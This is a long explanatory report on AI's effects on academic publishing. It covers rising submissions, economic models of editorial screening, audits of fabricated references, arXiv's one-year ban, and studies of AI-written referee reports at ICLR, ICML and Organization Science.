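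Growth has since sped up. In the first quarter of 2026, ScholarOne's journals received 33 percent more submissions than a year earlier, after growth of 17 percent the year before. Submissions rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl notes that people submitting low-effort papers may be choosing the journals least able to screen them out. But some of the difference is probably a statistical effect, because some journals will have been in the smallest group only after an unusually quiet 2025, and their numbers would have recovered anyway.

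ScholarOne's figures do not separate AI-written papers from others, but the rise is very large by historical standards. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by over 30 percent. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4 to 6 percent a year.

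### Kuhle's model: ignore, check or trust

Three economic models from 2026 describe where this could lead. The simplest is in Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026). Each author has a reputation, *ρ*, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct paper and loses *D* from using a wrong one. The reader can ignore a paper, trust it unchecked, or check it at a cost *c* and use it only if it is correct.

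- Ignoring it is worth 0.
- Trusting it is worth *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*.
- Checking it is worth *ρV* − *c*.

Readers therefore ignore authors whose reputation is below *c*/*V*, check those between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*, and trust those above 1 − *c*/*D*. At a journal, these choices correspond to desk rejection, full review and acceptance on reputation.

The cost *c* reflects what else readers could do with their limited time, so it rises when more papers compete for attention. Suppose that *V* is 1, *D* is 2, authors' reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and authors value having one more paper as much as having a paper used. If the cost of writing then falls by about 63 percent, *c* can rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

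| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers ignored | reputation below 0.2 | reputation below 0.5 |
| Papers checked | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Papers trusted unchecked | above 0.9 | above 0.75 |
| Total number of papers | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Number checked | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share checked | 73% | 29% |

Readers used to read papers by an author with a reputation of 0.4 and check those by an author at 0.8. Now they ignore the first author and believe the second without checking. As the effort of writing approaches zero, the range of reputations at which readers check papers shrinks to a single point, here two thirds, and readers believe everyone above it and ignore everyone below.

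The outcome reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, as computer-checked proofs may do in mathematics. Readers then check work by a wider range of authors, including less established ones.

Readers could also ask an AI to summarize the literature. Kuhle shows that this works only if enough papers reach their conclusions independently. Suppose careful papers are right 80 percent of the time and all other papers copy one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, a summary that follows the majority will also be wrong once more than 37.5 percent of papers are copies.

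The model leaves out the quick look an editor takes before deciding. Readers in the model know only the author's reputation unless they check the paper in full. The editors of *Organization Science* seem to learn quite a lot from a short reading, so they probably need to rely on reputation less than the model implies.

### Achim's model: ambition as the signal

In Achim's model, the editor cannot observe a researcher's ability and judges by a paper's scope, or how ambitious and extensive it is. Broader papers take more effort to produce, and strong researchers are more willing than weak ones to broaden a paper in exchange for less scrutiny. The editor decides in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who offer more time when they expect their work to establish more scientific knowledge.

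When papers take less effort to produce, the editor has to demand more scope to deter weak researchers, just as the reader in the first section's example had to demand more pages. But reviewers have to check everything the editor demands, which eventually takes more time than they have. The editor can also make the reviews of strong and weak papers more alike, but this uses scarce reviewing time on weaker papers. Reviewers then verify less knowledge per hour and offer fewer hours, which adds to the loss. In one version of the model, if 10 percent more reviewing time would yield 5 percent more verified knowledge, this drop in hours makes the loss a third larger.

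The main result is that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier to produce cannot increase verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The decline can level off if the editor ends up treating everyone the same. If the editor could see researchers' ability directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge, so the damage comes from losing a signal of ability rather than from the number of papers.

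Achim cites data from a major submission system in which reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 but only 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over that period, however, so reviewers accepted at least as many in total as before.

### Bichler and Gopal's model: substance against polish

Bichler and Gopal study how authors divide their effort between substance, meaning what a paper establishes, and presentation. They compare a journal, whose reviewers judge whether work is important, with an online platform that uses AI only to check whether work is technically sound.

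If the goal is more substantive work, the journal does better than the platform only when

reviewers' weight on presentation ÷ their weight on substance < *κ*/*r*

Here *κ* is the cost of presentation, and *r* (written *ρ* in the paper) measures how much work on presentation and work on research interfere with each other. When polishing gets easier, the right-hand side falls, so a once harmless taste for good writing can start to draw effort away from the research. One of the paper's numerical examples shows this change with *r* at 0.01.

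| Cost of presentation | Threshold | Reviewers' relative weight on presentation | Substantive effort with journal | Substantive effort with platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Reviewers give presentation more weight in the second row because, among serious authors in this model, more able ones produce more of both substance and polish. A reviewer who wants to predict the quality of serious authors' work should therefore still consider how well it is written. But Bichler and Gopal stress that the journal does worse only in special conditions. In this example, presentation takes at most a two-hundredth as much effort as substance.

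The paper also describes a "credibility trap." If a journal accepts worthless papers, its acceptance becomes less valuable, and serious authors may then go elsewhere, which makes acceptance less valuable still. In one example, 97 percent of serious authors submit when there is one worthless submission for every ten serious authors, and 73 percent when there are four. At almost seven, participation falls to 29 percent and then suddenly to zero. Participation would not recover by itself if the worthless papers later went away.

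The example assumes that reviewers accept worthless papers as often as good ones. *Organization Science* invited revisions for its most heavily AI-written submissions only about a quarter as often as for those with the least AI writing. The comparison is rough because a paper written with AI is not necessarily worthless, but it suggests that a good journal is some way from this trap.

### Where the models disagree

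Kuhle's and Achim's models disagree most clearly about who gets too little scrutiny. In Kuhle's model, unknown authors get no scrutiny. In Achim's, the editor gives the weakest researchers more scrutiny than their work justifies, because a decent review of a modest paper makes them less eager to imitate an ambitious one. The models differ because Kuhle's readers know every author's reputation, which Achim's editor doesn't. Real editors usually know something about some of the authors.

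They also differ on whether polish stops being useful. In Achim's account, the drawbacks of relying on polish grow steadily, while Bichler and Gopal find that reviewers may sensibly give it more weight as it becomes easier to produce. That result depends on a pool of serious authors. If worthless papers are common and more polished than serious ones, they find that reviewers should count polish against a paper, which is closer to the pattern in Kusumegi and colleagues' data.

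Reviewers do not seem to have reached that point. Bichler and Gopal analyzed 150,634 reviews for ICLR from 2024 to 2026. In 2024 and 2025, when two reviewers scored the same paper equally on soundness and contribution, the one who gave it one more point for presentation tended to rate it about 0.2 standard deviations higher overall. A reviewer who likes a paper may score everything higher, so this is weak evidence that presentation itself changes the overall rating.

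Finally, the models predict different kinds of decline. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a journal can collapse suddenly, while the readers in Kuhle's model and the reviewers in Achim's adjust step by step. Journals' submission records over the next few years could help decide between them. If a journal that had accepted many poor papers suddenly lost established authors, that would support the credibility trap, especially if they stayed away after its standards recovered.

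### Authors who write in a second language

Kusumegi and colleagues' output figures suggest that AI has reduced the advantage native English speakers have in science. The 89 percent rise on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names in Asia was more than double the 40 percent rise for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But names are a crude guide to first language, and posting more preprints doesn't mean that good work gets recognized.

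The results at *Organization Science* are less encouraging. Editors desk-rejected submissions from teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other submissions, and heavy AI use did not narrow the gap. Before ChatGPT, the AI detector gave both groups almost the same scores, so it does not seem to mistake second-language English for AI text.

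Thiel gives a reason AI might not help authors trained in German or French traditions. Flesch scores reward short sentences and common words, which she considers Anglo-American preferences, and she says these authors often organize a complex argument differently. A chatbot can correct their English and still leave an argument that looks badly organized to an American editor. She also suspects that many papers with 30 to 70 percent AI text contain real research by such authors.

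Thiel is right that a readability score doesn't measure an idea's value. But the editors rejected papers after reading them, not because of a score, and no direct evidence supports her guess about the middle group. Someone could test that guess by having experts judge plain summaries of the rejected papers, all written in the same style. If the experts liked many of the papers by authors who write in a second language, the journal would be losing good work because of its prose.

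### A wider range of sources

AI may also help researchers find work they would have missed. Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed 246 million views and downloads on arXiv to see what happened after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Bing users opened books 26 percent more often than people who came from Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited.

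Authors' reference lists changed in the same direction. After adopting AI, they were about 12 percent more likely to cite books, and their references were on average about four and a half months newer. They did not cite famous papers more often, as some people had feared they would. These changes are small, and citing a book doesn't show that the author read it. But the Bing result at least shows people opening the sources, and it doesn't depend on an AI-text detector.

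### Did pressure to publish cause the strain?

Dahl argues that the surge "is not primarily a technology problem". Researchers need publications to get jobs and funding, and AI has only made it easier to respond to that pressure. Reviewing was under strain long before ChatGPT. Achim cites figures from six ecology and evolution journals, where the share of invitations that led to a review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015.

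Gartenberg and colleagues tested the role of incentives. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, which now includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then increased their output in those journals much more than others. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published equally often before the ranking but had responded less to it. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more to the ranking also increased their AI-assisted submissions more. The pattern was similar when the researchers excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. They call their measure of incentives noisy because schools do not announce what they pay or promote people for.

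Incentives that date from 2005 help explain who used AI to submit more, but not why submissions jumped after 2022. Both AI and the incentives seem necessary for the increase, because easier writing would matter much less if nobody gained from an extra paper. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that universities should judge scholars on their best few contributions. He acknowledges that many count papers instead because judging quality takes longer and is subjective, and that public universities often use counts to guard against bias.

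### Will editors fall back on names?

If editors can no longer judge a paper by its prose and don't have time to check everything, they may rely more on who the authors are and where they work. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that this would undo much of AI's benefit to outsiders. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly turned from proposals to work histories.

Reviewers respond to authors' names. In a 2022 experiment that Kuhle cites, referees judged a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. Of the referees who saw only the laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the junior researcher's. Many journals hide authors' names from reviewers for this reason, but the editor who makes the desk decision can usually see them, and a reviewer can often find the preprint online.

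That experiment measured how much names mattered before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they matter more now. Kusumegi and colleagues' warning is a forecast, and Kuhle derives a similar one from assumptions, so neither measures a change. The large gap in desk rejections between English-speaking and other countries at *Organization Science* doesn't measure a change either, because it is an average over the whole period.

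The journal's records could provide a first test, since they include each team's earlier submissions. If editors now rely more on names, the gap in desk rejections between newcomers and regular authors should have widened since 2022 among papers of similar quality. Quality is hard to measure without using the editors' own decisions. Repeating the 2022 experiment would avoid that problem, because every referee would again see the same paper.

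## Invented references in research papers

An editor who no longer trusts a manuscript's prose can still look at its reference list. A biomedical paper cites about fifty works on average. The list used to suggest that the author knew the field and that each claim taken from another work had support. A long and relevant list also took some work, since authors, like lawyers, had to find a source before they could cite it, but a language model can produce references without that step. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, warn that fabricated or inaccurate references call the basis of the whole work into question.

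Reviewers rarely look up references. They volunteer to judge the methods and the argument, and checking that fifty cited papers exist, at two minutes each, would take 100 minutes, without reading any of them. Reviewers weren't checking before AI either. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) cites earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

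Invented references are also hard to spot by eye. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a model-generated reference to a nonexistent article on single-session therapy. The listed first author works on that subject and has published with the two listed co-authors, the volume number fits the year, and the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) starts like the journal's others.

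### The *Lancet* audit

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter published in *The Lancet* in May, gives the largest count of individual cases. It covers 2.47 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the PubMed index.

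Software compared each of these references with the record its number led to. Further filters, including a language model, removed mismatches caused by formatting problems or loosely shortened titles. The researchers then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the paper, and as an error if the paper existed under a different number.

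They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The twelvefold rise that news reports often mention is the one in the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold. The jump from 1 in 458 to 1 in 277 looks more sudden than it was, because the first figure is an average over a year in which the rate was climbing. Between the last quarter of 2025 and early 2026, the number of fabricated references per paper grew by only about 11 percent.

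Most of the affected papers (2,564) had one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check in a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique were fabricated, all credited to real urologists.

The audit does not prove that AI was the cause. The steep rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have come out, but CIDRAP reports that the researchers also considered paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, that together contained 15 fabricated references. A paper mill may well use a chatbot too, so the AI and paper mill explanations overlap.

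### Why the true number is probably higher

Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the software's precision at 91 percent, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The study did not measure how many fabricated references it missed, but the number is probably far higher than 360. It excluded the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier. Most of these were websites, books and reports, but an invented paper has no identifier of its own either. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that many fabricated references entered the audit only because publishers' or archives' software had wrongly matched them to real papers. If so, the excluded references may include many of the worst fakes.

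Other methods give much higher figures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. Even before ChatGPT, some titles could not be found because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimate that PubMed Central alone gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. For all four archives, they put the 2025 total at 146,932, assuming the trend up to August continued.

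This method can't identify which references are invented, and anything else that has made titles harder to match since 2022 would inflate the estimate. But Naddaf and Quill also report a higher rate. *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference screening, used software to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one reference that didn't seem to exist. That is 1.6 percent of the full sample, about seven times the *Lancet* letter's rate for the same year, though the sample covers all subjects and includes books and conference papers. The letter is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total.

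Zhao and colleagues also provide better evidence that AI is responsible. On arXiv, invented references are more common in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers that show more of these signs. Many papers contain a few invented references and hardly any contain mostly invented ones, as one would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one.

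### Conference papers

Papers at machine-learning conferences also contain invented references, although researchers in the field should know better than most that chatbots produce them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had passed review by three to five experts. The data come from GPTZero, which sells software for finding such references, but its staff also checked each one by hand.

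Audits covering several years show a sharp rise in invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences. The share with an invented reference rose from about 0.3 percent in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no untraceable references at four computer science conferences in 2021, but 38 in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

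*GhostCite* (2026) reports less dramatic results. In 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, it found invalid citations at a rate of 1.61 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89 percent over the previous five years. Ordinary carelessness probably explains part of the earlier rate. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5 percent of the 97 researchers surveyed for the study said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. This can spread one author's bad reference to other papers.

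### Nobody on the other side

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers when the *Lancet* researchers did their audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about most of the others, so the figure mainly suggests that nobody had been checking for invented references.

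In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers usually have a reason to look up each citation in a brief, because they are paid to find its weaknesses and a made-up case can discredit the other side. Opposing lawyers uncovered the false citations in the Tennessee, Nebraska and British Columbia cases this way. Journals have no equivalent of opposing lawyers. A reviewer who finds an invented reference gains nothing, and a reader who finds one later has to write to an editor and wait.

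The scientist named on an invented paper is the person most likely to notice it, but also benefits from the extra citation. Naddaf and Quill describe the case of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who was notified by Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited an article of his that he didn't recognize. He reported it, and the journal corrected the reference two months later. One of the citing paper's co-authors blamed a chatbot's suggestion that had slipped in during drafting. Cabanac studies fabricated papers, so he had more reason than most researchers to follow this up.

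Journals catch some invented references before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of them. Grounded AI finds roughly ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. But Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into print and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. These findings can all be true, because editors like Johnston reject the whole manuscript and the 85 percent covers only papers that were published.

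Editors also disagree about what to do when a published paper has an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who used to edit two leading medical journals, want journals to retract any such paper, partly to make other authors check their references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction is fairer when one or two incidental references are wrong, and that many of these are probably honest mistakes. Retracting a sound clinical trial over a bad reference in its introduction would deprive readers of a real result. An invented reference matters more in a review article, because the papers a review cites are its evidence. Reviews also had a 57 percent higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

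### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced that authors would lose the right to post there for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, as 404 Media reports, were invented references, a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. After the year, arXiv will post these authors' papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

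Dietterich argues that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". He treats an invented reference as a signal of carelessness, since a careful author can avoid one with little effort. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found some support for this. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, although the moderators were not systematically checking reference lists. About 79 percent of the invented references still got past the moderators.

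According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv identifies suspect papers through software and readers' complaints, and typically holds all listed authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says in the article that the later condition applies "in a number of cases" and usually ends after three peer-reviewed papers. These terms are milder than those Dietterich announced. A section chair has to confirm each ban, according to The Next Web, and authors can appeal.

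### Objections to the ban

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he notes that thousands of manuscripts a year may break it, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If staff pursue only a few cases, authors have little to fear. Software can't yet replace their judgment. Of the 100 most suspicious publications in *Nature*'s check, 22 had genuine references. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv is publicizing the penalty to deter people. This could work with few bans, but only on authors who think they might be caught.

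Some scholars also find a one-year ban too harsh for a first offense. It seems harshest on co-authors, since someone who only ran the statistics can be banned because a colleague let a chatbot format the references. arXiv responds that everyone who signs a paper takes responsibility for all of it. Invented references do become much rarer as teams grow, perhaps because more people read the draft, which gives arXiv's position some support. But arXiv makes an exception for collaborations of thousands, where it would leave the team to identify and punish the person at fault, and a team of ten could often do the same.

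Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban because she sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills. But if invented references are spread as thinly as Zhao and colleagues found, the ban will also affect many ordinary authors who were careless once. Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI reviewing company, objects that banned authors will post elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work.

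The rule also misses real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references and harder to detect. Better tools won't necessarily reduce it. Tay checked 100 references from two AI search tools built for researchers and found that all of them existed, but such tools can still misdescribe the papers they retrieve. An opposing lawyer who looks up a case will often notice that it has been misdescribed, but software that only confirms a paper exists can't detect this. In the rule's defense, arXiv can prove that a reference was invented, whereas people can often dispute whether a source was misread.

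### Since the ban

There is little information on enforcement. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that in May arXiv banned a group of authors over invented references, but it doesn't say how many. arXiv is testing language models as moderators, and Dietterich says they are far from ready.

The ban has not reduced the number of submissions. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July 2026, 40,000 in September and 42,000 in October despite a new limit on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But authors may be checking their references more carefully. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhao and colleagues' audit on papers posted since May and comparing arXiv with a server that has no such ban. If invented references became rarer on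 both, better AI tools would be a likelier explanation than the ban.

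## Referee reports written by AI

When a manuscript passes an editor's first screening, outside experts read it and write referee reports, which the editor must also judge. Editors can't repeat a reviewer's work, so they have relied partly on how thorough a report looks. Reports at *Organization Science* average about 1,100 words. A report of that length that questioned a particular regression or pointed out a missing control group was good evidence that a qualified person had read the paper, because anyone else would have found it hard to write.

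Reviewers have few other reasons to be careful. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that nearly all of them work for free, and that overburdened graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. Authors seldom learn who reviewed their paper. The editor knows the reviewer's name, but not whether the reviewer spent a day on the report or had a chatbot write it from the manuscript file.

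### A fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026

The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. In late 2025, authors complained about reviews that looked machine-written, and the computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis. Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, responded by running about 75,800 reviews through its detector, which sorts text into five levels from fully human to fully AI. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half.

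Emi measured false alarms by running the same software on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Pangram sells detection software and wants conferences to use it, but the check was sensible.

The check does not cover reviewers who read the paper, wrote rough notes and had a chatbot turn them into prose. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human reviews that AI had polished as AI-written. The 21 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how many reviews a chatbot worded than of how many reviewers skipped the paper.

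Reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, so Emi thinks many reviewers let AI judge the papers for them. If AI had only reworded the reviewers' opinions, the scores should have stayed the same. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared 9,000 fully AI-written ICLR reviews with 9,000 human ones, all of papers about language models. The AI reviews' scores averaged 4.43 and the human reviews' 4.13, a difference of about 7 percent (the paper says 10). But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, which would produce the same gap.

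AI reviews were also longer, and Emi complains that much of the extra text was filler. Authors then have to answer questions they may have seen from their own chatbot before submitting.

### Why ICML rejected reviewers' own papers

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, offered two reviewing policies in 2026. Policy A banned language models. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Authors could require Policy A for their papers, and reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

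In March 2026, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers under Policy A had used a language model anyway, in 795 reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2 percent of all submissions. The organizers caught these reviewers by marking the manuscript files, not by relying on an AI-text detector. A chatbot given a marked file would usually leave a recognizable trace in its review, and a person checked every flagged case. False accusations were very unlikely, but the method mainly caught people who pasted in a chatbot's output without changing it.

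The penalty makes sense because volunteer reviewers have no fee to lose, and careless ones might welcome being dropped from the pool. Most ICML reviewers do have a paper of their own at stake, because the conference requires qualified authors to review. Kim, Deng and colleagues, several of whom helped run the conference, later traced the 497 papers to 398 of the reviewers. The others presumably had no paper that depended on their reviewing, so the penalty could not affect them.

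The reviewers had agreed to the ban, and some had insisted on AI-free reviews of their own work. The penalty is harder to justify for their co-authors, who lost a paper over a review they may never have seen. arXiv's ban on careless authors also affects co-authors, but they had at least put their names on the faulty text.

The penalty may also be too weak to deter people who don't mind breaking the rule. In an anonymous survey after the reviewing had ended, which excluded those already caught, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If that rate held for all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, nearly five people escaped for each one caught. A rule-breaker thus had about a one-in-six chance of losing a paper. Since ICML accepts only 27 percent of papers, the expected loss was about 4.5 percent of the value of an acceptance. For an author who values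 an acceptance at 200 hours of work, that is nine hours, and a chatbot that saves two hours on each of five reviews would save ten. Reviewers who edit the output face even less risk.

Those who admitted doubtful uses of AI often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was acceptable. A harsher penalty would not give them more time. ICML also offers free registration to the top quarter of reviewers, but rewards can favor the wrong reviews if they depend on how reviews look. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

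### What happens to reviews when people use AI

ICML also ran a randomized trial of the ban. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, it randomly assigned a tenth to reviewers who could not use AI. These papers had an average score of 3.31 and an acceptance rate of 27.0 percent, compared with 3.32 and 26.5 percent for the rest. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7 percent longer, and the researchers overseeing the reviews rated them slightly higher.

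The trial shows that the choice of policy hardly mattered, but it's weak evidence about the effect of AI because so many reviewers broke the rules. Pangram classed 59 percent of sampled reviews as human-written for the papers moved to the ban, and 37 percent for the others. If using AI raised a review's score by 0.1 points, that difference in use would change the average score by only about 0.02 points, too little for the trial to detect.

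*Organization Science* has better data on how AI changes the text of a review. By early 2026, more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual style. Going from no AI text to all AI text made a review 2.4 standard deviations less readable on the Flesch scale but had no clear effect on its length, unlike at ICLR.

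The AI-written reviews also focused relatively more on theory and less on data, and as a group they covered a narrower range of topics. But the researchers measured topics by counting words, and their list for theory includes "framework" and "mechanism". If chatbots use such words more than people do, part of the shift may be in vocabulary rather than substance.

Editors rejected papers at about the same rate when the reviews contained more AI text. The researchers suspect that editors ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. If so, the AI reviews did little harm to decisions, but editors had to do more of the work themselves.

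### How good are AI reports?

The most detailed comparison of AI and human reviews is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and others from AI systems that could read the papers' data and code files. The scientists counted a criticism as fully useful if it was correct, important and well supported.

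| Reviewer | Correct | Fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more important points when they were right. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer in useful criticisms by more than chance would easily explain. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The researchers consider this limit a stricter test for AI, but it may also have raised the AI systems' average by making them leave out weaker points.

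Newer models seem to be more accurate. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reports by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reports by well-paid experts. The AI reports made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and contained no invented sources. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reports, and three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing which report was the AI's. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, the editors preferred the AI report in a large majority of cases. When GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript, it picked the AI report in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

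That is strong evidence that AI gives good advice on a draft. But the experts wrote for a Harvard service that helps authors improve papers before submission, so the study did not test who should decide what gets published. It also did not measure whether the papers improved.

Planting errors in papers tests AI reviewers without relying on a judge's taste. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms or test human reviewers. People may well do worse, since Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

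AI is less dependable when it has to give a verdict. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), Hamroun had four models review 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles, and another did so for all of them. The models caught between 17 and 60.5 percent of the flaws Hamroun planted. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5's scores for ICLR papers separated accepted from rejected submissions by only about half as much as human scores did, and that two open models barely separated them.

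Agreement with human decisions is a poor test of quality, though, because a model could disagree with a committee and be right. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

AI can also help without writing the report. In a randomized study at ICLR 2025, a language model generated comments on more than 20,000 draft reviews, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Blinded evaluators found the revised versions more informative. With this approach, the review is still based mainly on the reviewer's own reading, but it does little for an editor who can't find a reviewer.

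### Did a person read the paper?

An editor could once get some evidence from a referee report of both its quality and whether a person had read the paper. Editors now have to consider the two separately, because a report can be excellent even if nobody read the paper, and a person who reads every page can still write a poor one. ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise and expressly made no judgment about the quality of their reviews. King and Worthington measured quality, which did not require knowing whether a person had been involved.

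The quality of a report matters most to an author who wants to fix a paper, and a chatbot that finds a real mistake in the statistics is more useful than a tired expert who skims the introduction and asks for more citations. AAAI, another AI conference, added one labeled AI review to the human reviews of each paper, so authors could compare them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, found that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for spotting technical errors, but thought the AI made too much of minor issues. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, objects to making authors wait half a year for reports that their own AI could have written in seconds.

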